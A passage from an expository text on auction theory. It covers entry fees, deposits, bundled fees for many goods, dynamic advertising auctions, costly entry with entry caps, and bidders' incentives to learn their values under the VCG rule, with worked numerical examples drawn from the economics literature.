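The auction then earns 0.374 on average. Because bidders find the two formats equally attractive, each still pays 0.122 to enter, and total revenue rises to 0.618. But truthful bidding is no longer a dominant strategy. Each bidder needs to know the distribution of her rival's values to work out her bid, and if the two bidders' distributions differ, the one with the lower value may win.

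### Bidders who lack cash

A bidder may find the fee worth paying but lack the money. She may still be able to borrow to buy the good, which a lender can take as security, but the right to bid is worse security because it may turn out to be worthless. If each of the two bidders can pay only 1/12 in advance, the seller does best to charge that and set a reserve price of 1/2, which yields 7/12 in total. If the bidders have more cash, the seller can raise the fee and lower the reserve, as with the larger deposits above.

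Krähmer and Strausz also apply their result on deposits to suppliers. A supplier whose costs overrun may file for bankruptcy to escape an unprofitable contract, whatever its terms. Buyers often demand a performance bond, a sum that the supplier pays at the start and gets back on completing the work, but the supplier's cash and access to credit limit its size. In employment, the law may limit such bonds. California, for example, bars employers from demanding a cash bond from applicants.

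*Dynamic Screening with Liquidity Constraints* (Krähmer and Strausz, 2024) studies a supplier who cannot bear a loss in any single period. In each of two periods in its example, the supplier can produce a good worth 1 to the buyer at a cost drawn uniformly from [0,1], so the total expected surplus is 1. If the supplier had ample funds and did not yet know its costs, the buyer could sell it the whole business in advance for 1. A supplier without funds cannot accept, because it could not cover high costs. If the buyer offers 1/2 for the good in each period, the supplier produces only when its cost is below 1/2, and the buyer's expected gain is 1/2 in total.

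The buyer can improve on this by delaying the supplier's profit. In the best contract, the supplier breaks even in the first period and earns any profit in the second, when that profit also covers possible losses. Unlike withdrawing, running out of money is not the supplier's choice, and others can verify it. The contract could therefore end the relationship if the supplier's funds run out, which would expose a supplier that had understated its costs. Krähmer and Strausz find that being able to do this does not raise the buyer's profit.

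### A seller who changes the rules

Once both bidders have paid 1/6, the seller has the same incentive as in an ordinary auction to maximize revenue. A reserve price of 1/2 would raise the auction's revenue from 1/3 to 5/12. Together with the fees, the seller would collect 3/4, which is more than the good is worth on average to the bidder who values it most. Each bidder would lose 1/12 on average.

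Bidders who foresee the reserve pay only 1/12 each to enter, as they would if the seller had announced it, and total revenue is 7/12 instead of 2/3. Bidders break even in both cases, so only the seller loses money when bidders don't trust it.

With a single bidder, the temptation is greater. The seller would like to charge 1/2 for the right to take the good free, but would then want to charge another 1/2 for the good. A bidder who sees this coming pays only 1/8 in advance, and revenue falls from 1/2 to 3/8. More competition makes the problem smaller. For n bidders with uniform values the loss is

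n/(n + 1) × (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹,

the average value wasted when nobody's value reaches 1/2. This is 0.125 for one bidder, 0.083 for two and 0.013 for five.

The seller can solve the problem by promising to return all the fees if it sets any reserve price. Adding a reserve would then gain the seller 1/12 in the auction and cost it 1/3 in refunds. This works only if someone can enforce the promise and the bidders can detect a disguised reserve, such as a bid the seller submits under another name.

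### One fee for many goods

A seller with many goods can come close to full extraction even from a buyer who already knows all her values. Suppose the buyer has independent values, uniform on [0,1], for 100 goods. If the seller prices the goods separately, the best price for each is 1/2, and expected revenue is 25. The seller could instead charge a single fee for all 100 goods. The buyer's total value averages 50 with a standard deviation of only 2.9, so a fee of 44.2 is about two standard deviations below the average. She accepts it about 98% of the time, and the seller earns about 43 on average. A right to withdraw makes no difference here, because the buyer already knows her values when she pays.

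| Number of goods | Fee for all of them | Chance that the buyer accepts | Expected revenue | Revenue from separate prices | Average total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 89% | 3.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 44.2 | 98% | 43 | 25 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 477 | 99% | 474 | 250 | 500 |

*Price Discrimination by a Many-Product Firm* (Armstrong, 1999) showed that this works much more generally. If a consumer's tastes for different products are independent, a firm that sells many products earns almost the whole surplus by pricing each at cost and charging a fee a little below the average consumer's gain. This is because the average gain grows in proportion to the number of products, while the standard deviation of the gain grows only with the square root of that number. By Chebyshev's inequality, a total with mean μ and standard deviation σ falls below (1 −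 ε)μ with probability at most σ²/(ε²μ²). For n uniform goods this bound equals 1/(3nε²), which approaches zero as n grows for any fixed discount ε. For the fee of 44.2, the bound guarantees only that the buyer refuses at most a quarter of the time, though she actually refuses about 2% of the time.

Averaging fails if the values move together. If the buyer's 100 values are always equal, their total is as hard to predict as a single value. The best fee is then 50, which she accepts half the time, so the seller earns 25, no more than from separate prices. For tastes correlated across products, Armstrong proposes letting consumers choose from a menu of fees, each with its own set of prices.

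Averaging over many auctions also doesn't necessarily help with risk aversion when the seller charges the fee before bidders know their values. A bidder with utility −exp(−2x) will pay up to 0.122 to enter one two-bidder auction and up to 12.2 to enter 100 independent ones. If she were risk neutral, she would pay up to 16.7 for the 100. Under this utility function, the amount she deducts for risk grows in proportion to the number of auctions. Her total gain becomes more predictable relative to its size, but the amount she might lose still grows.

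### Many goods and several bidders

With several bidders, the seller can't let one buyer take everything, and each bidder's gain depends on what the others bid. The VCG auction with a median fee therefore charges each bidder the median of her gain given the others' bids, and she accepts with probability one half. If her gain comes from many goods, the median is close to the average, so the fee captures a substantial part of the gain. Selling the goods separately works better when her gain comes mostly from one or two of them.

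Yao's *An n-to-1 Bidder Reduction for Multi-item Auctions and its Applications* (2015) proved that simple auctions of this kind earn at least a constant fraction of the highest possible revenue for any number of bidders and goods. *Learning Multi-item Auctions with (or without) Samples* notes that the guarantee of one eighth counts only the entry fees from the VCG auction, not what winners pay for the goods, so the true revenue is higher.

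The seller normally needs to know the distribution of values to set the fees. *99% Revenue with Constant Enhanced Competition* (2021) also considers auctions in which this isn't necessary. The seller can instead set a bidder's fee using the bids of that bidder's active rivals and of other bidders who take no part in the sale itself.

These guarantees apply to bidders who value a set of goods at the sum of the goods' separate values. *Simple Mechanisms for Subadditive Buyers via Duality* (Cai and Zhao, 2017) extended them to a wider class called XOS, in which a bidder has several lists of values for the goods and values any set at the highest total that one of the lists gives. The paper used a sequential sale, in which bidders arrive one at a time and each may pay a fee for the right to buy the remaining goods at posted prices. The widest class in this literature is subadditive values, for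 which two sets of goods are never worth more together than separately. For this class, the best guarantee known for sequential sales is a fraction of order 1/log log m, where m is the number of goods. This fraction shrinks extremely slowly as m grows.

*Simultaneous Auctions are Approximately Revenue-Optimal for Subadditive Bidders* gives the first guarantee of a constant fraction of the optimal revenue when values are subadditive. Its mechanism sells all the goods at once in separate first-price auctions, or in all-pay auctions, where losers also pay their bids, and adds either a personal entry fee or personal reserve prices. The proof uses the fact that without fees, for any bidder and any set of goods, the gain she could obtain from the set plus the seller's revenue on it is at least half of what the set is worth to her. A good part of the value therefore goes to the seller or stays with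 the bidder, and in the second case a fee can collect some of it.

Second-price auctions lack this property. If the second-highest bid is low, the winner's high bid can keep a rival from gaining anything and still bring the seller almost nothing.

| How bidders value sets of goods | Sequential sale with entry fees | Simultaneous second-price auctions with fees or reserves | Simultaneous first-price auctions with fees or reserves |
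|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the parts | Constant fraction | Constant fraction | Constant fraction, for regular distributions |
| XOS | Constant fraction | Not known | Constant fraction |
| Subadditive | Order of 1/log log m | Not known | Constant fraction |

Paying a late fee also signals to rivals that a bidder probably has high values, which changes their bids in a first-price auction. *Multi-item Non-truthful Auctions Achieve Good Revenue* (2020) avoids this by entering everybody's bids, including those of bidders who refused the fee. If a bidder who refused wins a good, the seller discards it and charges nobody. Bidders then compete as they would without fees, but the seller wastes some goods, which a seller who cares about efficient allocation would not want.

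### Fees in repeated auctions

An early fee is more realistic when bidders take part in a long series of auctions. Nedelec and colleagues think it implausible that, in many one-off auctions, bidders know only the distribution of their own values. An advertiser that will bid on web pages over the coming months fits the theory better, because it can estimate how much it usually values a page but not what each of the next thousand will be worth.

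Averaging also makes the fee easier to accept. For 100 independent auctions with two bidders and uniform values, the seller must charge each bidder 16.7 to collect the full surplus. Each bidder's total gain before the fee has a standard deviation of about 2.4. If the seller charges 12 instead, a bidder who stays to the end has about a 98% chance of gaining more than the fee, compared with 35% after paying 1/6 for a single auction. The seller then earns about 57 of the total surplus of 67, which is more than the 42 from reserve prices.

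But a bidder will pay upfront for 100 auctions only if she believes that 100 will take place. Nedelec and colleagues point out that bidders who doubt this are likely to refuse the fee, and that Agrawal and co-authors (2018) adapted these schemes to such bidders. *Dynamic Mechanisms with Martingale Utilities* observes that advertisers also expect to inspect what they are buying before they pay, which makes upfront fees impractical. Much of the research therefore imposes a participation constraint in each round, so that the seller never charges a buyer more than the current item is worth to her.

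Ashlagi, Daskalakis and Haghpanah (2016), in *Sequential Mechanisms with ex-post Participation Guarantees*, illustrate the problem with the example of an executive who may need to fly to a meeting next week. If the seller charges her the flight's expected value in advance, the seller takes the whole expected surplus, but she loses money whenever the meeting falls through. If she must never lose money in any week, it might seem that the seller can do no better than wait and post the revenue-maximizing fare each week. With values uniform on [0,1], that fare is 1/2, and the seller's expected revenue over two weeks is 1/2.

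The seller can do better by linking the weeks. Suppose the seller also offers this week's flight for 7/8 with next week's flight free. The traveller pays 3/8 more than the usual fare this week, and her expected gain next week rises by the same amount, from 1/8 to 1/2, so the offer is just worth taking. If her value this week is at least 7/8, she can accept without making a loss in either week. The seller then receives 7/8, compared with an average of 3/4 from the two ordinary fares. Offering a range of smaller prepayments for smaller discounts raises expected revenue over the two weeks from 0.5 to 0.549. The prepayment is an entry fee for next week's sale, which the traveller pays out of this week's gain.

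The advantage of linking the sales can be much larger. Ashlagi and colleagues use an example from Papadimitriou and co-authors in which every posted price for either good earns 1 on average. The buyer's values go up to n for the first good and eⁿ for the second. Separate sales earn 2. In the linked sale, the buyer names an amount b, pays b for the first good, and gets the second free with probability b/(n + 1). The second good is worth n + 1 on average, so this chance is worth exactly b to her, and she has no reason to name less than her full value for the first good. The seller earns 1 + ln n, or about 7.9 when n is 1,000, so the advantage over separate sales grows without limit as n rises.

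In the best scheme that Ashlagi and colleagues derive, the buyer pays her full value for whatever she gets in every round except possibly the last, in return for better terms later. The seller only needs to keep a single number summarising what the buyer has earned so far, not every past bid. A simpler scheme guarantees at least half of the highest possible revenue from one buyer. In it, the seller chooses at random between posting the best price in each round and using a rule under which the chance of getting an item depends only on earlier reports.

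Mirrokni, Paes Leme and colleagues independently solved the same problem in *Optimal dynamic mechanisms with ex-post IR via bank accounts* (2016). In their mechanism, the seller keeps an account for the buyer. Each round's payment and allocation depend on the buyer's bid and balance, and the balance then rises or falls.

These schemes need forecasts, since what the seller can charge today depends on how much the buyer expects to gain later. *Non-Clairvoyant Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Mirrokni, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2020) studies sellers who set the terms of each auction without using the distributions of values in future auctions. *Non-Clairvoyant Dynamic Mechanism Design with Budget Constraints and Beyond* (Deng, Mirrokni and Zuo, 2019) adds limits on what buyers can spend. Its scheme still earns a constant fraction of what the best scheme would earn with all the information available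 in advance.

If the seller collects the fee over the first few rounds, buyers gain almost nothing until later, which may put new customers off. *Dynamic Mechanisms with Martingale Utilities* therefore adds the requirement that a buyer always expects to gain as much from the next item as from the current one. Its scheme uses two price floors. The buyer gets the item if she bids above the lower, "hard" floor, and she pays the smaller of her bid and the "soft" floor. Even with both restrictions, the shortfall from full extraction is close to the smallest possible as the number of auctions grows.

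Sellers can use these ideas without charging an explicit entry fee. In *Dynamic Mechanism Design in the Field* (2017), Mirrokni, Paes Leme and colleagues tested a dynamic second-price auction on online advertising data and found that it could raise revenue by 17% compared with fixed reserve prices. Buyers could have gained less than 0.2% in relative terms by bidding something other than their true values, so they had little reason to do so.

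## Entry fees when taking part is itself costly

So far a bidder's only expense before the auction has been the fee she pays the seller. Taking part can also use up time and money that nobody receives. A construction firm prepares detailed proposals before it bids for a contract, and a buyer at a used-car auction must travel there and wait. *Second Price Auctions with Private Entry Costs* adds the cost of raising credit for large sales such as spectrum auctions.

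Unlike an entry fee, an entry cost reduces the surplus. It also discourages bidders from entering even if the seller charges nothing, so adding a fee may drive away bidders worth having.

### Why free entry can be best for the seller

McAfee and McMillan (1987), in *Auctions with Entry*, assume an unlimited supply of potential bidders. Each can spend an amount k to learn her value and bid, and bidders keep entering as long as they expect to gain at least k from the auction.

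As before, a bidder's expected gain from a second-price auction without a reserve price equals the amount by which her presence raises the winner's expected value. She enters if this amount exceeds k, which is also the condition for her entry to increase the surplus. The right number of bidders therefore enter without any help from the seller, whose revenue is

E[highest value among n bidders] − nk − the bidders' net gains.

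If bidders enter until they only just break even, the last term is zero and the seller collects the whole surplus. A reserve price then only hurts the seller, because it sometimes leaves the good unsold and keeps bidders away. In Myerson's model, the seller uses a reserve price to take rent from bidders who will come anyway, but here entry has already removed that rent. McAfee and McMillan point out that, consistent with this result, many sellers set no reserve price.

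The seller ends up bearing the entry costs even though the bidders pay them. When k rises, fewer bidders enter and revenue falls.

Because the number of bidders must be a whole number, those who enter usually keep a little rent. With values uniform on [0,1], the first four bidders add 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and 1/20 to the winner's expected value. If the cost of taking part, k, is 0.06, three bidders enter and the fourth stays out. The seller then expects to earn 0.5 from the auction, and each bidder expects to keep 0.083 − 0.06 = 0.023. If the seller charges each bidder this amount as an entry fee before they learn their values, expected revenue rises to 0.57, which is the whole surplus after entry costs. With a higher fee, at most two bidders would enter, and the seller could collect no more than 0.547.

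The fee matters more when potential bidders are scarce. If there are only two and k is 0.1, both enter and would each keep 0.067 without a fee, so the seller should charge each of them 0.067. Free entry is best when there are more potential bidders than can enter without expecting a loss.

McAfee and McMillan apply their result to the US Department of Defense, which has subsidised second suppliers to compete with the existing producer of a weapons system. Under the model's assumptions the subsidy is unnecessary, because a second firm will enter without it if the competition it brings is worth the cost. If the entry cost k is at least 37% of the gap between the highest and lowest possible values, a single supplier is best.

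### Two bidders who cannot coordinate

If all potential bidders are alike, it is unclear which of them will enter. Levin and Smith (1994), in *Equilibrium in Auctions with Entry*, therefore assume that each enters with the same probability q, which makes entering and staying out equally attractive.

Suppose there are two potential bidders with values uniform on [0,1] and an entry cost of 0.3. Before this cost, a bidder gains 1/2 on average if she is alone and 1/6 if her rival also enters. She is indifferent about entering when

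(1 − q)/2 + q/6 = 0.3,

so q = 0.6. Both bidders enter with probability 0.36, exactly one with probability 0.48 and neither with probability 0.16. The seller earns money only when both enter, so expected revenue is 0.36 × 1/3 = 0.12. The expected surplus is

0.48 × 1/2 + 0.36 × 2/3 − 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.12,

where 1.2 is the average number of entrants. The seller collects the whole surplus, but it is a small one.

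Neither a fee nor a subsidy can improve on this as long as the bidders decide independently. For any q the surplus is 0.4q − q²/3, which is highest at q = 0.6. Levin and Smith prove more generally that the equilibrium q maximizes the surplus, because a small increase in q changes the surplus in proportion to an entrant's expected gain after costs, which is zero in equilibrium.

A reserve price of 1/2 earns the seller the most when two bidders are certain to attend, but it would earn nothing here. Even a lone bidder would expect to gain only 1/8 from the auction, so neither bidder would spend 0.3 to enter.

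The seller can do much better by deciding how many bidders enter. A bidder who is sure to be alone expects to gain 1/2 from the auction, so she will pay the seller 0.2 for admission on top of her entry cost of 0.3, and she receives the good. No arrangement produces a larger surplus, because a second bidder would raise the winner's expected value by 1/6 but add 0.3 in entry costs.

| Seller's policy | Probability that each bidder enters | Probability that nobody enters | Revenue and surplus |
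|---|---|---|---|
| No fee or reserve price | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.120 |
| Fee of 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.113 |
| Subsidy of 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.113 |
| Reserve price of 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.108 |
| One bidder admitted for a fee of 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.200 |

The limit on entry is essential. If the seller charged 0.2 and let anyone in, a bidder would break even only if her rival were certain to stay out, so if both enter with the same probability, that probability must be zero.

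Moreno and Wooders set out the general procedure, called an entry cap. The seller invites applications and admits the number of bidders that maximises the surplus, choosing at random if more apply. The fee equals what a bidder expects to gain with that many entrants, minus her entry cost. Applying is safe, because a rejected applicant spends nothing and an admitted one at least breaks even. If all potential bidders have the same entry cost, the seller collects the largest possible surplus however many apply.

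Without a cap, extra potential bidders make the seller worse off. In the example, a third potential bidder reduces revenue from 0.12 to 0.098. As the number of potential bidders grows without limit, revenue falls towards 0.072, and the chance that nobody enters rises towards 45%.

Levin and Smith explain in two steps why removing a potential bidder increases the surplus. Suppose one potential bidder disappears and the others keep the same probability of entering. The surplus doesn't change, because what she would have added equals what she would have spent. The others then adjust their probabilities to the new best level, which increases the surplus. Levin and Smith conclude that sellers of unusual or complicated items, which are expensive to evaluate, gain the most from restricting the list of qualified bidders.

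### Efficient entry and the VCG rule

Entry need not be random, even without a cap. The example also has an equilibrium in which one bidder enters and the other stays out. This produces the full surplus of 0.2, but without a fee the lone bidder keeps all of it.

Moreno and Wooders credit Stegeman (1996) with showing that a second-price auction always has an efficient entry equilibrium if the reserve price equals the seller's own value, even when bidders differ. The reasoning resembles the proof that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy. If one bidder changes her entry decision while the others keep theirs, her expected gain after costs changes by exactly as much as the expected surplus does. When the entry decisions already maximize expected surplus, she therefore cannot gain by changing hers. Bidders may still end up in a worse equilibrium, such as the one where both enter at random.

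*Optimal Auctions with Endogenous Entry* (Ye, 2004) studies bidders who also learn about each other after they enter. Construction firms, for example, may discover who else is bidding when they collect the blueprints for a job. Bidders who started out alike then hold different beliefs about their rivals. Entry still drives their expected gains to zero, so an optimal auction must produce the largest surplus and always sell to the entrant with the highest value.

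First-price auctions often fail to give the good to the bidder who values it most. A bidder who learns that her rival is probably stronger tends to bid closer to her own value than the rival does, and sometimes wins a good that the rival values more. In a second-price auction, beliefs about rivals do not affect bids.

Ye then uses Myerson's result to show that if a bidder with the lowest possible value pays nothing, all optimal auctions have the same average payments as the VCG rule, whatever bidders believe about their rivals.

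The individual payments must match too if bidders' beliefs can vary enough. Suppose a bidder may learn that her rival's value is uniform between 0 and s, where s could be any positive number. Her average payment must equal the VCG average for every s. Raising s slightly adds only the payments she makes when the rival's value is close to s, so these must also equal the VCG payments. Since this holds for every s, the two payment rules are the same. Under these conditions, the second-price auction is essentially the only optimal sealed-bid auction whose rules depend on the bids alone.

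Ye also gives an example in which the second-price auction performs badly. Two bidders know which of them values the good more, but must spend money to learn their exact values. The lower-ranked bidder stays out because she cannot win, so the other gets the good for free. A first-price auction earns more because it gives both bidders some chance of winning.

An entry fee would fix the second-price auction in this case. If the two values are uniform on [0,1], the higher one averages 2/3, so the higher-ranked bidder would pay a fee of 2/3 minus her entry cost to bid unopposed. The seller would collect the whole surplus without needing to know which bidder ranked higher.

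### When the good is worth the same to everyone

With private values, a new bidder may value the good more than anyone already present. Levin and Smith also consider a good that has the same unknown value for everybody, such as an oil field. A second bidder then adds nothing to the value of the sale, but she may enter hoping to beat her rival. Too many bidders enter, so the seller should charge a fee to discourage some of them, even though this makes it more likely that nobody enters.

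Harstad (2011), in *Endogenous Competition Alters the Structure of Optimal Auctions*, shows that a seller facing a fixed number of bidders can add to revenue by charging a fee, releasing information and switching to a more profitable auction format, but that these tools become substitutes when bidders decide whether to take part. Without a reserve price, revenue then depends only on how likely each potential bidder is to take part, and the seller can reach the probability that maximizes revenue by adjusting the fee alone.

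Harstad's example compares a second-price auction with an English auction, in which bidders openly raise the price, for an asset worth between 0 and 10. If three bidders always attend, the English auction earns 4.875 on average and the second-price auction 4.833, a difference of 0.042. If there are instead five potential bidders, and each must spend 0.177 to estimate the asset's value, the difference shrinks to less than 0.002 because bidders profit less in the English auction and so take part slightly less often. Either format earns the maximum of about 4.422 with the right entry fee, which is 0.038 for the second-price auction and 0.028 for the English auction.

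A reserve price can also reduce participation, but it is a worse tool than a fee because it sometimes prevents a sale after bidders have already spent money to take part. Levin and Smith find that, if the seller cannot charge a fee in sales of this kind, a reserve price that applies only when a single bidder turns up raises revenue.

### Bidders with different entry costs

With private values, the case for free entry weakens if bidders have different entry costs that the seller cannot observe. Moreno and Wooders give the example of companies bidding for a firm, where only some bidders need a regulator's approval. The last bidder to enter breaks even, but those with lower entry costs keep a rent.

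Free entry still maximises the surplus among policies that leave bidders to decide independently whether to enter. Because the surplus is at its maximum there, a small fee hardly reduces it. The fee does take a noticeable amount from the bidders, so the seller gains by charging it.

The seller can also collect some of this rent with a reserve price, but Moreno and Wooders prove that the seller should always replace it with a fee. If the fee reduces bidders' expected gain from entering by as much as the reserve price did, the same bidders enter and keep the same rent. The good is now sold whenever somebody enters, and the seller receives the extra surplus.

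Their numerical example has two potential bidders with values uniform on [0,1] and entry costs uniform between 1/4 and 1/2.

| Seller's policy | Revenue | Bidders' total gain | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fee or reserve price | 0.061 | 0.046 | 0.107 |
| Best reserve price, 0.097 | 0.073 | 0.025 | 0.098 |
| Best fee, 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.023 | 0.098 |
| At most one bidder, with a fee of 0.144 | 0.096 | 0.035 | 0.131 |

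The entry cap again raises revenue the most, and it also increases the surplus. Although it limits entry to one bidder, it raises the average number of entrants from 0.60 with the best fee alone to 0.67, because bidders are more willing to apply when they know they will face no rival. The seller still cannot extract the full surplus, since a bidder with a low entry cost pays the same fee as one with a high cost.

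As the number of potential bidders grows, fees and reserve prices matter less. But a cap remains useful if the lowest possible entry cost is above zero, because it still prevents too many or too few bidders from entering.

### Bidders who know their values before they enter

Samuelson (1985) studied bidders who already know their values but must pay to prepare a bid. This cost keeps out bidders with low values, just as an entry fee of the same size would if charged after bidders learned their values. If two bidders have values uniform on [0,1] and an entry cost of 0.3, only those with values above √0.3, or about 0.548, enter. On average, the seller earns 0.143, and the two bidders together keep the same amount after entry costs.

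Free entry again maximises the surplus, but it no longer maximises revenue, because bidders with high values keep an information rent that entry doesn't remove. The revenue-maximising reserve price is 0.289, which raises the cutoff to 0.711 and revenue to 0.186. A fee of about 0.21 with no reserve price would have the same effect. The surplus falls from 0.286 to 0.254, of which the bidders still keep 0.067.

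Some sellers can choose whether bidders learn their values before deciding to enter. Vagstad (2004), in *Early information in auctions with entry*, gives the example of a car auctioneer who can advertise the make, year and colour of each car. Buyers know their own tastes, so they can use the advertisement to work out what a car is worth to them before they travel. Those with little interest stay home, but those who come now have private information, so the seller must leave them a rent.

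The table applies Vagstad's formulas for two bidders with uniform values. In the first column, the seller charges a fee only when both bidders are certain to enter. In the second, the seller admits the best number of bidders and charges each bidder her expected gain after costs.

| Entry cost | Uninformed bidders, no cap | Uninformed bidders, cap and fee | Informed bidders, best reserve price |
|---|---|---|---|
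| 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.417 |
| 0.1 | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.326 |
| 0.2 | 0.270 | 0.300 | 0.250 |
| 0.3 | 0.120 | 0.200 | 0.186 |
| 0.4 | 0.030 | 0.100 | 0.134 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.091 |

The seller does better to keep bidders uninformed and sell them the right to bid when entry is cheap. If entry is expensive enough, the seller gains from telling bidders their values first, because fewer of them then waste money on entering. Informing them becomes worthwhile at an entry cost of about 0.22 without a cap, but only at about 0.33 with a cap and a fee.

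Vagstad concludes that sellers have too little incentive to inform bidders, because the bidders keep part of the benefit. Many real bidders fall between the extremes modeled by Samuelson and by Levin and Smith. In *Identification in Auctions With Selective Entry*, Gentry and Li (2014) model bidders who see an imperfect signal of their value before deciding whether to enter. Their framework includes both of those models as special cases.

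### Paying bidders to enter

Innocenti, Doni and Menicucci (2026), in *Information Design and Entry in Auctions*, find a case in which the seller should subsidize entry instead of charging for it. Each of two bidders values the good at either 0 or 1. A strong bidder is more likely than a weak one to have a value of 1, but bidders don't know whether they are strong or weak unless the seller tells them. They learn their values only after they incur the entry cost.

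If the seller can charge a fee but cannot set a reserve price, and the entry cost is not small, the seller does best to bring in a single bidder and charge her a high fee. If the seller can also set a reserve price, it can collect almost the entire surplus by paying nearly all of the bidders' entry costs and setting the reserve price just below 1.

For example, suppose that entry costs 0.2. The seller refunds 99% of this and sets a reserve price of 0.99. A bidder then makes a profit of 0.01 if her value is 1 and no rival with a value of 1 has entered. Otherwise she makes none. Let p be the probability that her value is 1, and r the probability that an entering rival's value is 1. Her expected gain after costs is

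0.01 × p(1 − r) − 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.01 × [p(1 − r) − 0.2].

The expression in brackets is what her entry adds to the surplus. She receives 1% of the benefit and bears 1% of the cost, so she wants to enter whenever her entry increases the surplus. The seller gets nearly all of the surplus.

Whether a weak bidder should enter depends on how strong her rival is. If weak bidders have a value of 1 with probability 0.4, a second weak bidder adds 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 to the expected value of the sale, which is more than the cost of 0.2. If her rival is a strong bidder whose probability is 0.8, she adds 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 and should stay out. Once the seller tells both bidders how strong each one is, the weak bidder makes the right choice in both cases. A single entry fee with no reserve price would leave more rent to bidders with better prospects, but here every bidder's rent is close to zero.

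The scheme works because only a bidder with a value of 1 is worth selling to, so with a reserve price of 0.99 the seller collects 99% of the winner's value without preventing any useful sale. If two bidders had values uniform on [0,1], the same reserve price would leave the good unsold 98% of the time. Innocenti and colleagues acknowledge that with such values, only a reserve price of zero would allocate the good efficiently, and the seller could then no longer recover the subsidy. With an entry cost of 0.3, a 99% subsidy would bring in both bidders and cost the seller 0.594, while the auction would earn only 0.333.

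## Why the VCG rule gives bidders the right incentive to learn

In most of the entry models above, a bidder who pays the entry cost automatically learns her value. In practice, she can often bid without investigating, and has to decide how much to find out. Ozbek (2026), in *Auction Design with Private Priors and Costly Learning*, gives the example of the 2024 sale of AssetMark Financial Holdings. Five bidders reached the second round, where they could search a detailed virtual data room and meet managers before making final offers.

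Bidders who expect to lose may not investigate. *How Competition Shapes Information in Auctions* (2023) cites the US spectrum auction of 1994–95, in which the Los Angeles licence sold for only $26 per person while less profitable licences fetched more. Pacific Telesis already operated in California and looked certain to win, which may be why its rivals did not investigate properly and bid cautiously. The low price hurt the seller, but it does not by itself show that the rivals learned too little, since investigating a licence that somebody else values more is largely a waste.

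### A bidder's gain and society's gain

Bergemann and Välimäki (2002) proved in *Information Acquisition and Efficient Mechanism Design* that, with private values, the VCG rule allocates the good efficiently and gives bidders the right incentive to learn, even if the seller cannot see how they gather information.

Suppose that each bidder i chooses an experiment eᵢ, a way of learning about her own value, at a cost cᵢ(eᵢ). The experiment gives her an estimate of her value. Because she is risk neutral, she bids this estimate as though it were her value, and a bidder who learns nothing bids her average value. The VCG rule then leaves her W − W₋ᵢ, the total value with her minus the highest total the others could reach without her. Her expected gain after learning costs is

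Uᵢ = E[W] − E[W₋ᵢ] − cᵢ(eᵢ),

and the expected surplus after everybody's learning costs is

S = E[W] − c₁(e₁) − … − cₙ(eₙ).

If bidder i switches to another experiment while the others keep theirs, E[W] and her own cost change, and both changes affect Uᵢ and S equally. The others' costs stay the same. So does E[W₋ᵢ], because it depends only on the other bidders' estimates, which her findings don't affect when values are private. Uᵢ and S therefore change by the same amount, so an experiment is worth its cost to her exactly when it is worth its cost to society.

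Monderer and Shapley (1996) call a game an exact potential game if there is a single function of all the players' choices, the potential, that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever she alone changes her choice. *Optimal Auction Design under Costly Learning* points out that learning before a VCG auction is such a game, with S as its potential. If the bidders' experiments together maximise S, no bidder can gain by switching alone, because any gain to her would raise S above its maximum. Efficient learning is therefore an equilibrium. An entry fee due beforehand does not change this, because a bidder owes the same fee whichever experiment she chooses.

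### Two bidders with values of 0 or 2

Suppose two bidders, A and B, each independently value a good at 0 or 2 with equal probability. Each can learn her value exactly or learn nothing, in which case she bids 1.

If neither bidder learns her value, the winner pays 1 for a good worth 1 to her on average. If only A learns hers, half the time she bids 2 and gets the good for 1, and half the time she bids 0 and B gets it for nothing. If both learn, a bidder profits only when her value is 2 and her rival's is 0. This happens a quarter of the time, and she then gains 2.

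| Who learns | A's expected gain | B's expected gain | Expected revenue | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

These figures leave out the cost of learning. When A learns, she gains 0.5 and the surplus also rises by 0.5. B gains too, but the seller loses the same amount, so together they still get 1, the average surplus if A had stayed away. If B then learns too, neither she nor society gains anything, because whenever A's value is 0, B may as well have the good whatever it is worth to her.

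If learning costs 0.2, it is efficient for exactly one bidder to learn. The surplus after costs is then 1.3, compared with 1 if neither learns and 1.1 if both do. This is also an equilibrium, since the learner gains 0.5 from information that costs her 0.2, and her rival would gain nothing by learning too.

### Failing to coordinate

The bidders may still disagree about who should learn. The learner keeps 0.3 after costs and her rival keeps 0.5, so each would rather leave the work to the other. If they cannot coordinate, there is another equilibrium in which each learns with probability q, at which learning is just worth its cost:

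0.5(1 − q) = 0.2,

which gives q = 0.6. Both then learn with probability 0.36, duplicating the cost, and neither learns with probability 0.16. The surplus after costs averages 1.18. As with Levin and Smith's entry decisions, no other common probability would do better, but the surplus is 0.12 lower than if the bidders took separate roles.

Each bidder expects to gain 0.3 in this equilibrium, so a seller who charges each of them 0.3 beforehand collects the whole 1.18. The seller can do better by charging each bidder 0.4 and then publicly drawing lots to choose who should learn. Each bidder wants to follow the draw if the other does. Before the draw, each expects to gain 0.4, the average of 0.3 and 0.5, so both will pay the fee and the seller collects 1.3. A seller who can verify experiments could also charge for them directly, although Ozbek shows that allocating the good efficiently afterwards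 may not maximise revenue if bidders start with private beliefs about their values.

When there are several goods, there can also be an equilibrium in which too few bidders learn. Suppose a large bidder values a pair of licences at 3, and two small bidders each want one licence, worth 0 or 2 to them with equal probability. Each small bidder can learn her value at a cost of 0.1. If only one learns, good news raises the small bidders' combined expected value to 3, which only equals the large bidder's value, so her learning is worth nothing. If both learn, their combined value is 4 a quarter of the time, which adds 0.25 to the surplus for a total cost of 0.2. Each then gains 0.25 from learning at a cost of 0.1, so it is an equilibrium for both to learn. It is also an equilibrium for neither to learn, because neither can raise the surplus alone.

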